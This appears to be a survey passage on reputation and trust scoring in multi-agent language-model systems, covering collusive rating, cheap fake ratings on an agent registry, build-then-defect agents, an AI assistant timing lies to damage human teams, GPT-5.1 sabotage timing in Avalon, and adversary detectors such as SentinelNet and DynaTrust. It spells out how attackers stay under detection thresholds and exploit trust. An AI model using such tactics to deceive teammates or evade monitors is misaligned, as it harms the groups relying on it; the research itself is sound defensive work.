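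Language models may rate one another too leniently. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents gossip about their partners in games where each could gain by exploiting the other. Reputation kept the agents cooperating, and they cut ties with exploiters, but they preferred to pass on praise rather than criticism. If honest raters are lenient about bad work, colluders need fewer false ratings to outrank others.

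### A vote weighted by two reputation scores

DRF uses reputation to pick a team. In Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, it determines how much each agent's vote counts when a community decides what to accept into a shared knowledge base. An agent's voting weight is

wᵢ = γ · rᵢ + (1 − γ) · tᵢ

where rᵢ is its Beta score, tᵢ is its EigenTrust score, and γ sets the balance between them. A minimum and a maximum limit every weight, and newcomers stay at the minimum until they have taken part often enough.

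Blending the two scores requires care because their scales differ. Beta scores start at 0.5, whereas EigenTrust scores add up to 1 across the community, so with 100 agents they average 0.01. If γ is 0.5 and nobody rescales the scores, the Beta score adds 0.25 to a typical agent's weight and EigenTrust adds 0.005, so EigenTrust hardly affects the weight.

The agents in this system rate one another by whether their votes agree. An agent's Beta score rises when its vote matches the weighted majority, and its EigenTrust score depends on how often trusted agents have agreed with it. The exception is a strong penalty for agents that approved a contribution the community later retracts.

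Johnson tested the weights in a simulation of 100 agents that followed simple scripts instead of running on language models. Some voted honestly, some manipulated votes, some approved everything, and some copied the voter with the highest reputation. Five agents reviewed each contribution. The table shows the share of accepted contributions that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

| Voting system | 40% honest agents | 25% honest agents |
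|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Full system | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Full system without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Full system without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |

Reputation weights added 3.2 points in the milder setting and 6.9 in the harsher one. Hiding votes until everyone had voted added more, 8.2 and 8.6 points, because it stopped the imitators from copying. Discussion before the vote made no significant difference, but the simulation represented it only as a boost to the participants' accuracy. The scripted agents could not talk one another out of correct answers, so the weights' advantage over a majority vote may not hold against a persuasive adversary.

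Johnson also leaves coordinated attacks to later work. Some agents built trust before exploiting it, but they made up only 5% or 10% of the population, and Johnson does not report their effect separately.

Johnson argues that honest agents should gain the most voting weight, but points out that the argument is circular. If honest agents already hold most of the weight, the group's decisions are mostly right, so honest agents gain more weight by agreeing with them. The same process would reward dishonest agents if they held most of the weight.

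Weighting votes by reputation brought no overall gain on real human ratings. Johnson replayed 202,315 ratings from Community Notes, the programme in which X users rate notes added to misleading posts. A majority vote matched the programme's own decisions on 99.1% of notes, and the weighted system matched them on 98.9%. The weighted system did better than the majority vote on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% against 98.0%) but worse on those with more than 200 (95.0% against 98.2%). Reputation seems to be more useful when there are few votes, as in a small group of agents.

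### Spotting an adversary without stopping it

Agents can also keep their ratings to themselves, which prevents an adversary from slandering anybody. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied this in negotiations between five agents. In each game, the agents had to settle five issues, such as a project's budget and location, with four options for each. Every agent had private preferences and a minimum it would accept. They took turns proposing a deal, which passed if at least four of the five supported it. If no deal passed within 15 rounds, the game ended without one.

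One agent secretly wanted every game to fail, but it had to pass for an ordinary negotiator. Among the honest agents, some were "hard bargainers" that held out for more than their minimum. The same five agents played 20 games in a row. They kept no transcripts between games, only a trust score for each of the others, which they updated in one of three ways:

- For a Beta score, the agent counted the good and bad things that each of the others had done.
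- With a rubric, it rated the others on five measures, such as how often they blocked a deal that would otherwise have passed.
- In the free-form method, it chose its own criteria. Most of the weight went to consistency and willingness to compromise.

An honest agent counted as identifying the adversary if it trusted the adversary less than each of the other three agents, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. By the fifth game, agents did so in at least 82.5% of assessments. Across all the games with two hard bargainers, free-form scores were the most accurate method for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about 98%, but the least accurate for Grok 4.1 Fast, at 75% to 89%. The rubric was the reverse, at about 75% for Gemini and 96% for Grok. Beta scores were the most dependable, at 89% to 95% for both models. The adversary's Beta score still stayed close to its starting value of 0.5 because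 agents reported few bad actions, which is another sign that language models are lenient raters.

Knowing the adversary did not reliably help the agents reach a deal. The table shows the percentage of games with free-form scores that ended in agreement. "Advice" means instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

| What honest agents received | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
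|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| Scores | 46.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Scores and advice | 53.5 | 68.5 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| Random scores and advice | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |

Without advice, none of the three kinds of score raised agreement significantly in any setting. With advice, free-form scores helped Grok in both settings and Gemini in one. Random scores did not help significantly, so the advice worked only when the scores carried information.

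Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok the advice along with the scores it had formed earlier without that advice. In the games with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the type of score. Letting Grok form new scores with the advice made no further significant difference, so the agents already had enough information in their earlier scores but had not acted on it.

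The voting rule explains much of this. A deal could survive only one rejection, and the adversary could always cast it, so every honest vote became decisive. In the games with two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failures with trust scores, and up to 48% of Grok's, included a deal that every honest agent could have accepted but that the adversary and one hard bargainer rejected. These bargainers usually knew who the adversary was, but they realised in only 0.8% of cases that the adversary's rejection made their own vote decisive.

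A weighted vote would not have depended on the agents drawing that conclusion. If the rule had ignored the adversary's vote and still allowed one rejection, all of these deals would have passed. But a rule that ignored the least trusted agent would sometimes have discarded an honest agent's vote, because with rubric scores, Gemini trusted an honest agent less than the adversary in about 10% of comparisons.

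### What open ratings look like in practice

The experiments so far had a fixed set of members. ERC-8004, the draft standard for registering agents on a blockchain, shows what happens when anybody can join and rate. Its ratings help users and agents choose whom to deal with. They are not used in voting, but a group that recruited members from such a registry might use them as starting weights.

An early draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client before that client could rate it. A later draft kept this requirement but acknowledged that fake identities could still inflate scores, and left it to others to work out which reviewers deserve trust. The version now in use has no such requirement, so anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it. An owner can get around this exclusion by opening a second account.

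Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all of the roughly 155,000 agent ratings on three blockchains up to May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid or used the agent.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
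| Reviewers flagged as probable fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flags depend on whether reviewers' accounts got their first money from the same source. Strangers could also share a source, for example if they use the same exchange, so some flagged reviewers may be genuine. But the largest groups rated many agents in turn with the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

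Manipulating a score is cheap because the registry's summary is a plain average. Even if no rating could exceed 100, raising an agent's average from m to a target τ would take only

n · (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

perfect ratings, where n is the number of ratings it already has. An agent with ten ratings and an average of 80 would need ten more to reach 90, which would cost about three cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that one is enough. In fact, the registry accepts numbers far above 100 and far below zero, so a single extreme rating can move any agent's average to any value. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating could reduce the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, to zero.

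They recommend using the median, limiting how much each reviewer can contribute, and treating accounts funded by the same source as one reviewer. A median resists a few extreme ratings, but not a large number of fake ones. Once flagged ratings are removed, about 87% of rated agents on Base have no ratings left, so a better formula would have little honest evidence to work with.

### Three defences and their limits

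Weighting raters by their own reputation is the most common defence, but it can make collusion worse. In the example with A, B, X and Y, the colluders score higher in the first round, so their ratings count more in the second. DRF's weights are also too even to put the honest agents ahead. Even if A and B started with a perfect reputation of 1 and X and Y with 0, A and B would score 0.52 and the colluders 0.58, assuming the weights of each agent's three raters add up to 1.

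Steeper weights would correct this only if the honest agents already had higher reputations. EigenTrust gives trusted members higher reputations at the start by naming them in advance. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) instead gives priority to an agent's own experience, so that second-hand reports can adjust its opinion of a peer but not overwhelm it. However, an agent misled by a persuasive adversary will count the encounter as a good experience.

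Hiding information until everyone has voted prevents imitation, and it was the most effective measure in Johnson's simulation. Hiding reputation scores during a debate should also help, since Batra and colleagues found that models defer to a peer with a strong record. Neither measure stops collusion, because X and Y can agree on their marks beforehand. Secrecy also makes raters harder to hold to account. As a compromise, Johnson suggests keeping votes anonymous but letting each agent verify that the system counted its vote correctly.

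The third defence is to tie ratings to something outside the group's control. For the programming tasks that Lou and colleagues used, the group could run the tests. Xiong and colleagues propose that each rating refer to a real payment or a confirmed task. This would make fake ratings more expensive, but a payment shows only that money changed hands, and colluders could pay one another and lose little more than the fees. *AgentValve* (2026) instead limits how much trust honest agents can extend to any part of the network, so a colluder gains nothing by adding fake identities around itself.

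Checks on the work itself are more informative, but they need a large weight. If the group blended each agent's average mark with a checked score of 0.9 for A and B and 0.5 for X and Y, the checked score would need almost half of the weight to rank the honest agents first. A group that can check only a few tasks might do better to use those checks to grade the raters. One checked task would show that X and Y had given 0 to good work, and the group could then discount their marks on every other task. The colluders' best response would be to mark fairly whenever a check seems likely and give false marks only on questions that nobody can verify.

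## What a trusted agent can do when it turns

A build-then-defect attack can use answers as well as ratings. The update rule determines how many bad answers a trusted agent can give before its score reflects the change, and the weighting rule determines how many of them the group adopts.

### How long a good record lasts

Suppose an agent gives 30 good answers and then only bad ones. The number of bad answers it takes to fall below 0.5, a newcomer's Beta score, is a fair measure of how long the old record protects the agent. Compare three update rules:

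- The plain Beta score counts every answer equally.
- A moving average starts at 0.5 and moves 15% of the way towards each new result, which is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one.
- A harsh Beta score counts each bad answer ten times.

| Update rule | Bad answers to fall below 0.5 after 30 good ones | The same after 300 good ones | Good answers to climb back to 0.9 (first case) |
|---|---|---|---|
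| Plain Beta score | 31 | 301 | 257 |
| Moving average | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Harsh Beta score | 4 | 31 | 338 |

After b bad answers, the plain Beta score is 31/(32 + b), which reaches 0.5 at the 30th and falls below it at the 31st. The harsh score is 31/(32 + 10b), which falls below 0.5 at the fourth. In the moving average, each bad answer multiplies the score by 0.85, so five leave 44% of it.

Under both Beta scores, an agent with a longer record of good answers can give more bad ones before it loses trust. This isn't true of the moving average, where old answers count for less over time, as they do with a forgetting factor.

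But the bad answers fade from the moving average too. After its first attack, an agent needs only 11 good answers to bring its average back above 0.9. It can then give four bad answers, fall just below 0.5, and start again. In the long run, it gives bad answers on four tasks in every 15, or 27%. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time gets three in 15 wrong, so the two have similar average scores. Unlike the honest agent's errors, the attacker's come in runs and on tasks it chooses, but an average doesn't show either difference.

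### The price of a harsh penalty

A harsh penalty is a better defence against this on-off pattern, since the attacker would need 338 good answers to recover. However, it also applies to honest mistakes. If an agent is right a share p of the time and each bad answer counts k times, its Beta score settles near

p / (p + k · (1 − p))

With k = 10, an honest agent that is right 80% of the time settles at 0.8/2.8, or about 0.29. That is well below a newcomer's 0.5, so even an honest agent would gain by changing its identity. To stay at 0.5 it would have to be right at least 10 times out of 11.

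*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) models a person's trust in a teammate with a Beta distribution that also weights successes and failures separately. The weights come from people's observed behaviour. A designer who sets them by hand has to decide how many honest mistakes to punish for each defection caught early.

The penalty can even help an attacker win its first dishonest vote. Suppose a defector with 30 good answers and no bad ones votes against three honest agents that are right 80% of the time. Under the plain Beta score, the honest agents have a total weight of 2.4 against the defector's 0.97, so they win if they agree. Under the harsh score, their total falls to 0.86 while the defector keeps its 0.97, so it wins even if they agree. That bad answer then cuts its weight to 0.74, and it loses the next vote if they agree.

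This advantage depends on the attacker having a better record than the honest agents. An attacker that makes as many mistakes as they do while building its record gets the same low score. It can avoid this by running on a stronger model or, if the group lets agents choose their tasks, by taking part mainly in easy ones.

Harsh scores also distort log-odds weights. Counting bad answers tenfold divides an agent's estimated odds of being right by ten, which subtracts ln 10, or 2.30, from its weight. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time should have a weight of 1.39 on a two-way question, but it gets −0.92, so its vote counts against its own answer.

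### Steep weights

Two weighting rules can produce opposite results from the same scores. Suppose three defectors have records of 97%, about the Beta score after 30 good answers, and seven honest agents have records of 70%. The defectors all back the same wrong answer, and the honest agents all back the right one. If weights are proportional to the records, the honest agents win by 4.9 to 2.9. If weights are the log-odds of the records, each defector weighs 3.48 and each honest agent 0.85, so the defectors win by 10.4 to 5.9. Under this second rule, two defectors would still outvote the seven honest agents, and it would take 13 honest agents to outvote three defectors.

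Honest agents with records of 70% accuracy will rarely all be right on the same question, so the next table gives the group's expected accuracy on two-option questions. It assumes that the honest agents' errors are independent and that a coin toss settles ties.

| Voting weights | All ten agents answer honestly | The three best agents defect |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 97.8% | 48.8% |
| Proportional to record | 99.3% | 32.9% |
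| Log-odds | 99.8% | 0% |

In this example, the log-odds rule does only two percentage points better than a majority vote when every agent is honest, and 49 points worse when the three defect. A majority vote is therefore the better choice overall if the defectors attack on more than about one task in 25. The gap would be smaller if most members were weak, because weighting helps an honest group more in that case.

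Capping each agent's log-odds weight at 1.0 gives the same accuracy as proportional weights in both columns. Compared with uncapped log-odds weights, the cap lowers the honest group's accuracy by half a point but prevents errors in about a third of the decisions under attack.

Steep weights do have one advantage in that they fall quickly. The weight here is the log-odds of an agent's Beta score, ln((r + 1)/(s + 1)), where r and s are the agent's good and bad answers. After 30 good answers, the first bad one lowers the score by only 3% but the weight by a fifth, from 3.43 to 2.74. If the honest agents' weights stay at 0.85, the three defectors win four votes before seven honest agents voting together can beat them.

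### A bound on the number of mistakes

Unlike these rules, the Weighted Majority algorithm comes with a guarantee that does not rely on the past resembling the future. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, designed it for combining prediction programs when nobody knows in advance which is best. For a group of agents answering two-way questions, it works like this:

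1. Every agent starts with a weight of 1.
2. The group returns the answer with the larger total weight.
3. The group learns the true answer. If its own answer was wrong, it multiplies the weight of every agent that erred by a fixed factor β, such as 1/2.

Let n be the number of agents and m the number of mistakes the best agent makes over the whole sequence of tasks. The number of mistakes M that the group makes is then at most

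M ≤ (ln n + m · ln(1/β)) / ln(2 / (1 + β))

With ten agents, a best agent that errs five times and β = 1/2, this is (2.30 + 3.47)/0.288, or about 20.

The proof follows the total weight, which starts at n. Whenever the group errs, agents with at least half of the total weight have given the wrong answer. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes at most n · (3/4)^M remains. The best agent has lost half its weight at most m times, so it alone still has at least (1/2)^m. A part cannot exceed the whole, which means that

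(1/2)^m ≤ n · (3/4)^M

In the example, the best agent keeps a weight of at least 1/32, or 0.0313. After 20 group mistakes, the total weight could still be 0.0317. After 21, it would be at most 0.0238, which is less than the best agent's weight, so the group cannot make a 21st mistake. Taking logarithms of both sides of the inequality gives the general bound.

The argument also works with more than two options. When the group errs, the winning wrong answer has at least as much weight as the correct one, so the wrong answers together have at least half the total weight.

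The proof makes no assumptions about the other nine agents. Even if they build up perfect records, collude and choose the worst moment to attack, the group will make at most 20 mistakes, provided the tenth agent makes no more than five. The limit is lower if several agents are reliable. Littlestone and Warmuth show that when k agents each make at most m mistakes, n/k replaces n in the formula. With seven such agents out of ten, the limit falls from 20 to 13.

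An extreme case shows how this differs from the reputation scores. Suppose nine of the ten agents are defectors that answer 30 questions correctly, while the only honest agent gets five of the 30 wrong. After that, the defectors always back the same wrong answer and the honest agent is always right. The table shows how many decisions the defectors win before the honest agent can stop them.

| Voting rule | Decisions won by the defectors |
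|---|---|
| Majority vote | No limit |
| Weights proportional to plain Beta scores | 253 |
| Log-odds weights from plain Beta scores | 24 |
| Weighted Majority, halving weights after every task | 9 |
| Weighted Majority, halving weights only when the group errs | 4 |

A Beta score adds each new answer to the old record, so it takes hundreds of bad answers to outweigh nine good records. Halving cuts an agent's weight by the same proportion each time, however good its record was. Littlestone and Warmuth prove the bound both for updates after every task and for updates only after the group's mistakes. Updating only after the group's mistakes does better here because the group made none during the first 30 tasks, so the honest agent lost no weight for its five errors and the defectors gained no advantage from their good behaviour.

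Setting β to zero gives the harshest version, the Halving Algorithm, which removes an agent after a single counted error. The group makes at most three mistakes if one of the ten agents never errs, but it can run out of voters if every agent errs sometimes.

### What the bound requires

The group has to learn the true answer after its mistakes. If it used the majority's answer instead, it would never appear to be wrong and would never cut the defectors' weights.

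The group can tolerate some wrong feedback. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on five tasks in the example, the best agent may appear to have made ten mistakes instead of five. The formula then allows 32 apparent group mistakes, and the judge's errors could hide five more, so the limit on real mistakes rises from 20 to 37. Late feedback can also lead to more mistakes. If results arrive ten tasks late, the defectors can win ten decisions before the group changes any weight.

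The guarantee is also weak when even the best agent is often wrong. If the best agent is right 80% of the time, it makes 200 mistakes over 1,000 tasks. With ten agents and β = 1/2, the group could make as many as 489, barely fewer than the 500 expected from tossing a coin. Cutting weights more gently, with β = 0.9, lowers the limit only to 455.

Choosing at random lowers it much further. Littlestone and Warmuth describe a version in which the group picks one agent for each task, with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns that agent's answer. It updates the weights after every task. An attacker with slightly more than half of the weight would win every weighted vote, but under this rule it wins only slightly more than half the time. The expected number of mistakes is at most

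(ln n + m · ln(1/β)) / (1 − β)

With β = 0.9, that is about 234 mistakes over the 1,000 tasks, close to the best agent's own 200. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) proves that the best randomized rule can halve the established bound for deterministic rules, apart from negligible terms. But randomization also lets a defector with a small weight win occasionally, even if every honest agent opposes it.

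No version protects a single high-stakes task. The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their cost, and the attacker can choose when they happen. In the example with nine defectors, every rule in the table gets the first attacked decision wrong, because the group has no evidence against the defectors until then. If 200 routine tasks are worth $1 each and the next is worth $10,000, a patient attacker will answer the routine ones correctly and attack on the $10,000 one.

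The eBay sellers with the fake painting followed the same plan, and updating reputations faster would not have helped their buyer. The group therefore has to limit an agent's power before an important vote, for instance by capping voting weights, requiring near-unanimity or asking a person to confirm the decision. Each of these measures loses some of the accuracy that reputation was supposed to add.

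### When the best agent changes

The Weighted Majority bound compares the group with one agent over the whole sequence. But the best agent may change, because a good one defects or the tasks become different. If the group has already cut the new best agent's weight many times, it takes a long time to trust that agent again.

Suppose agent P errs on 20 tasks in a row while agent Q is right, and the group halves an agent's weight after each of its errors. P's weight falls to about one millionth of Q's. If Q then defects and P is always right, Q wins 20 decisions before their weights are equal. Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is to stop cutting an agent's weight once it is below a small share of the total. With a threshold of 1.5%, P's weight never drops below 1/128 of Q's, and Q loses its lead after seven wrong answers.

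Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compare the group with the best agent in each stretch of tasks instead of the best agent overall. In their Fixed Share method, the group first reduces the weights of agents that did badly, then takes a small fraction α of every agent's weight and divides it equally among the others. As a formula, where vᵢ is agent i's weight after the reduction,

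new wᵢ = (1 − α) · vᵢ + α / (n − 1) · Σ vⱼ, summed over all j other than i

With ten agents and α = 1%, an agent that has lost nearly all its weight still gets about 0.1% of the total after every task. So if an agent's weight halves after each error, one reliable agent can outweigh nine defectors once they have each made about ten mistakes, however long they behaved well beforehand.

Adamskiy (2014), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, gives a bound for this method. Let T be the number of tasks, and divide them into m stretches, each with its own best agent. The group's extra loss, compared with following the best agent in every stretch, is at most

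ln n + (m − 1) · ln((n − 1)/α) − (T − m) · ln(1 − α)

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the group gave to the correct answer, so a 50:50 guess has a loss of 0.69. For ten agents, 1,000 tasks, two changes of best agent and α = 0.002, the limit is 21.1, about the total loss from 30 such guesses. If the best agent never changed and the group shared no weight, the limit would be 2.3. Each change therefore adds about 14 guesses' worth of loss to the limit. Adamskiy also reports a proof that no other method can give better guarantees on every stretch of tasks at once.

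Like a moving average, sharing weight has the drawback that a defector can rebuild its position quickly once it resumes good behaviour, because every agent with a bad record gets a little weight back. A larger α helps the group drop a traitor sooner but also makes this recovery easier.

### An attacker that plans around trust

In the experiment by Musaffar and colleagues, an AI assistant timed its lies according to how much trust it would lose. Each of 25 teams, made up of three students and the assistant, played 25 rounds of a trivia game. In each round, everyone answered separately, the students discussed the answers, and each student divided influence points among the team's four members. The team scored the points that had gone to members with the correct answer. The students then saw who had been right, so they had the immediate feedback that a reputation score needs.

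For the first ten rounds, the assistant did not attack and was right 75% of the time. In each of the other 15, a planning program, not a language model, decided whether the assistant should lie. The program predicted how the students would allocate their points after a lie or a true answer, and chose whichever it expected to do the most damage over the following rounds. When the assistant lied, it backed the answer of the student with the best record, if that student was wrong, so the lie looked like agreement with the team's most reliable person.

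Musaffar and colleagues tried two versions of the attacker, one using the Beta model of trust and the other a small neural network trained on people's behaviour in the game. Teams scored lower against both, but only the loss caused by the neural network was statistically significant. The students learned to distrust the assistant, though only after it had done much of its damage, and they did not learn to trust their best human teammate more.

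Language models were vulnerable as well. Four models from OpenAI and DeepSeek received each team's answers, chat messages and record of who had been right, then allocated the influence points themselves. All four scored significantly lower during the attack. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, partly because they had done best before it. GPT-4o mini scored about the same with only the last three rounds as with the full history, but it scored lower without the chat messages.

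These results probably overstate the effect of misplaced trust, because the assistant also stopped helping when it attacked. Even a team that ignored it would have lost its correct answers. On the other hand, the attacks on the language models were replays of those on the students, and a planner that learned how a particular model allocates trust might do more damage.

### Sleeper agents in a game of deception

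Language models can also develop a build-then-defect strategy without a planning program. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played 188 games of *The Resistance: Avalon*, in which a secret minority tries to sabotage the group. The five-player version has three "good" players and two "evil" ones, and only the evil players and one good player, Merlin, know who is on which side. For each mission, a leader proposes a small team and all players vote on it. Team members then secretly choose success or failure, and the mission fails if any of them chooses failure. The good side needs three successful missions out of five, but it still loses if an evil player correctly guesses who Merlin is.

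An evil player can sabotage the first mission it joins, or let that mission succeed to gain trust for a later one. Ellawela counted the games in which evil players let early missions succeed, and compared three settings for how long the model reasoned before each decision.

| Games | Reasoning effort | Evil players let early missions succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison set | Low | 0 of 6 |
| Comparison set | Medium | 5 of 6 |
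| Comparison set | High | 4 of 6 |
| Other five-player games | Low | 27 of 76 |

In one game, a player called Eve let two missions succeed before she sabotaged a later one. The strategy appeared in 9 of the 12 games (75%) played with medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 36% of the larger set of low-effort games. If the games were independent, chance would produce so large a gap only about 1% of the time. But the players kept memories from one game to the next, so the games were not fully independent, and twelve games are too few to say how much reasoning effort matters.

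The experiment shows that GPT-5.1 can delay a betrayal when its role calls for one, and that it may do so more often with more time to think. But the instructions told evil players to appear trustworthy and to choose success or failure strategically, so the experiment does not show that a model would deceive its teammates without being told to.

Good reputations brought influence. After each game, the players learned everybody's role and wrote notes about one another, which they could read in later games. Ellawela ranked five players by the number of positive words written about them in these notes over 20 games. In the next 30 games, the top two joined approved teams 46% more often than the bottom two. The difference was 38% after excluding the times a leader picked itself.

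That trust was risky because the program assigned roles at random in every game. A player that had been good in the last game was no less likely to be evil in the next. Some players noticed this, and one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". Players also described one another as "straightforward" mostly when the player described had been good, but they wrote this after learning the roles, so it is not evidence that they could spot a traitor during play.

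Memory may still have helped the good side. In matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, the evil side won 40 games when players remembered earlier games and 48 when they did not. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Avalon gives every player an equal vote, so a trusted traitor is chosen for more teams and listened to more, but gains no voting weight. In a reputation-weighted group, it would gain voting weight too, and MiniRep's experiments test that situation.

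## Scores that remove agents during the work

A low voting weight comes too late to undo persuasion, so a group can use its scores earlier, to stop reading an agent's messages or to disconnect the agent. SentinelNet does this in debates, and DynaTrust does it in teams of agents that write software. Both also inspect the agents' current messages, so their results may come more from that inspection than from any record of past behaviour.

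### A detector trained on misleading messages

In *SentinelNet*, Feng and Pan (2025) first staged debates that included adversarial agents. The adversaries used persuasive rhetoric, exploited the pattern of who talks to whom, or tampered with messages between other agents. The debates produced more than 100,000 training examples, each containing the question with a summary of the discussion so far, a good message, a misleading message and a reference answer.

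In one example, the agents have to find the false statement in a list about lightning. The answer in the good message is the claim that swimming in a thunderstorm is a good idea. The answer in the misleading message is the claim that lightning kills about one person a day in the United States, supported by a long argument that an average of one a day does not mean one every day. The two messages are equally long and orderly, so the detector cannot rely on style.

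The detector is a small language model, Qwen2.5 3B, which learns to give each message a score R. The main part of its training loss is

−ln σ(R(good) − R(misleading)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss is 0.69 if the two messages get the same score, 0.13 if the good message scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore teaches the detector to score good messages higher than misleading ones, whatever the absolute scores.

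A second term has the same form, with the reference answer in place of the misleading message. Feng and Pan intend it to keep good messages in line with the facts. But as printed, it rewards the detector for scoring an ordinary good message above the reference answer, and the reward grows with the gap between the two scores.

### Cutting by rank

Agents that carry the detector are called sentinels. In each round of debate, a sentinel does the following:

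1. It scores every agent's message in the light of the question and the earlier discussion.
2. It ranks the agents and adds the k lowest to its blacklist.
3. It ignores the messages of every blacklisted agent, in this round and all later ones.
4. It summarises the remaining messages and uses them to write its own answer.

Because step 3 comes before step 4, a sentinel can discard a misleading message before it affects the sentinel's answer. The blacklists are private, so an agent that one sentinel ignores can still reach the others. Feng and Pan regard this privacy as protection against mistakes, but sentinels with identical detectors will tend to make the same mistakes.

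Cutting agents by rank also requires the right k. Suppose three of eight agents are adversarial and k is 2. The printed algorithm ranks all eight agents in every round, including those already on the blacklist. If two blacklisted adversaries keep getting the lowest scores, the algorithm selects them again each time and never removes the third. If it ranked only the remaining agents, it would cut two more in every round, leaving two of the eight after three rounds. Under either version, the sentinel cuts k agents in the first round even if every agent is honest.

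Removing agents from every debate can raise average accuracy even if most debates contain no adversaries. Suppose honest agents are right 80% of the time on two-option questions, their errors are independent, and removed agents lose their votes. Removing three agents from an honest group of eight lowers the accuracy of a majority vote from 96.7% to 94.2%. If three of the eight are adversaries that vote together for the wrong answer, removing them raises accuracy from 53.2% to 94.2%. Removing two of them and one honest agent by mistake still raises it to 81.9%. If the adversaries are always correctly identified, removing three agents from every debate improves average accuracy when more than about one debate in 18 contains three such adversaries.

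### What SentinelNet recovered

The training debates had five agents, one or two of them adversarial. The tests were harder, with three adversaries among eight agents, and the adversaries ran on a larger and newer model than the honest agents did. The questions came from six benchmarks, including ones on general knowledge, school mathematics and medical exams. Feng and Pan used the three attacks from training and three that were new to the detector. One of the new attacks planted instructions in the agents' input, another exploited biases such as anchoring, and the third adapted misleading content to the agents' replies.

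The paper's summary reports close to 100% detection within two rounds, but the results on individual benchmarks are lower. The detector classified between 85.9% and 92.1% of agents correctly, compared with 68% to 79% for two rival defences and 62.5% for labelling every agent honest. It wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of adversaries. These rates imply that it flagged about three agents per debate, which matches the number of adversaries. A group outside the laboratory would not know that number in advance.

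The summary also states that SentinelNet recovers about 80% of the system's accuracy after the first round of cuts and 95% after the second. These percentages are probably relative to the accuracy of an unattacked group, which was right 97% to 98% of the time. On that scale, a group scores fairly high even if it has recovered nothing. Under the persuasive attack, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% by the third round. This took the group from 72% to 92% of the unattacked level, but it regained only 73% of the accuracy lost to the attack.

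The detector also protected against unseen attacks, though less well. Accuracy ended at 90% to 94% for attacks in the training data and at 83% to 88% for the others. Feng and Pan attribute the difference to the unseen attacks being stronger. But accuracy under the unseen adaptive attack started at 74%, higher than under the persuasive attack, and rose only to 86%. This recovered about half of the loss, which suggests that the detector was worse at recognising the adaptive attack.

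The unattacked group's high accuracy also makes the test easier. If honest agents nearly always find the right answer, an agent that disagrees with the majority is probably an adversary. Removing dissenters might have worked almost as well as a trained detector here, but much worse on questions where an honest minority is right. Feng and Pan did not test this rule.

SentinelNet's only record of past behaviour is its blacklist, which starts empty for each task. A build-then-defect attacker therefore gains nothing from good behaviour on earlier questions, but its earlier attacks don't count against it either. Feng and Pan did not test the system without the blacklist, so their results do not show how much of the benefit comes from remembering bad messages and how much from detecting them. They argue that repeated scoring would catch attackers that distort the debate gradually or imitate good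 messages, but they did not test this either.

The inspection added between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds to rounds that took about half a minute, although the work it requires grows with the square of the number of agents.

### DynaTrust's audit, jury and trust score

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, inspect the instructions that agents send one another and also keep a trust score for each agent. Every agent starts with a trust of 1. An instruction then goes through up to five steps:

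1. A small language model, the fast auditor, checks the instruction. If it looks clearly harmless, the recipient carries it out.
2. Otherwise, the system assembles a jury of agents whose roles fit the subject and whose trust is high enough.
3. Each juror estimates the risk of harm and its own confidence, both between 0 and 1. A weighted vote decides whether to block the instruction.
4. The system updates the sender's trust.
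5. If that trust falls below 0.3, the system cuts all the agent's connections and puts a new agent in its place.

A juror votes to block if it puts the risk above a threshold, for example 0.85. The outcome of the vote is

Risk = Σⱼ Dⱼ · Tⱼ · Cⱼ / Σⱼ Tⱼ · Cⱼ

where Dⱼ is 1 for a vote to block and 0 for a vote to pass, Tⱼ is the juror's trust and Cⱼ its stated confidence. The threshold discards a good deal of information. If every juror puts the risk at 0.8, all of them count as votes to pass and the result is a risk of zero.

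Trust is a form of the Beta score, calculated as α / (α + β). A safe instruction adds ω to the good count α, and an unsafe one adds ω · Ψ to the bad count β. The weight ω is larger for sensitive tasks, and Ψ is an extra penalty, which Li and colleagues specify only as much larger than 1.

If Ψ is 10 and ω stays the same, an agent's trust settles below 0.3 only if it sends unsafe instructions more than 19% of the time. An attacker that keeps to a lower rate can stay in the group indefinitely. The same threshold applies to honest agents, so harsh penalties would also remove one that the audit wrongly flags more than 19% of the time.

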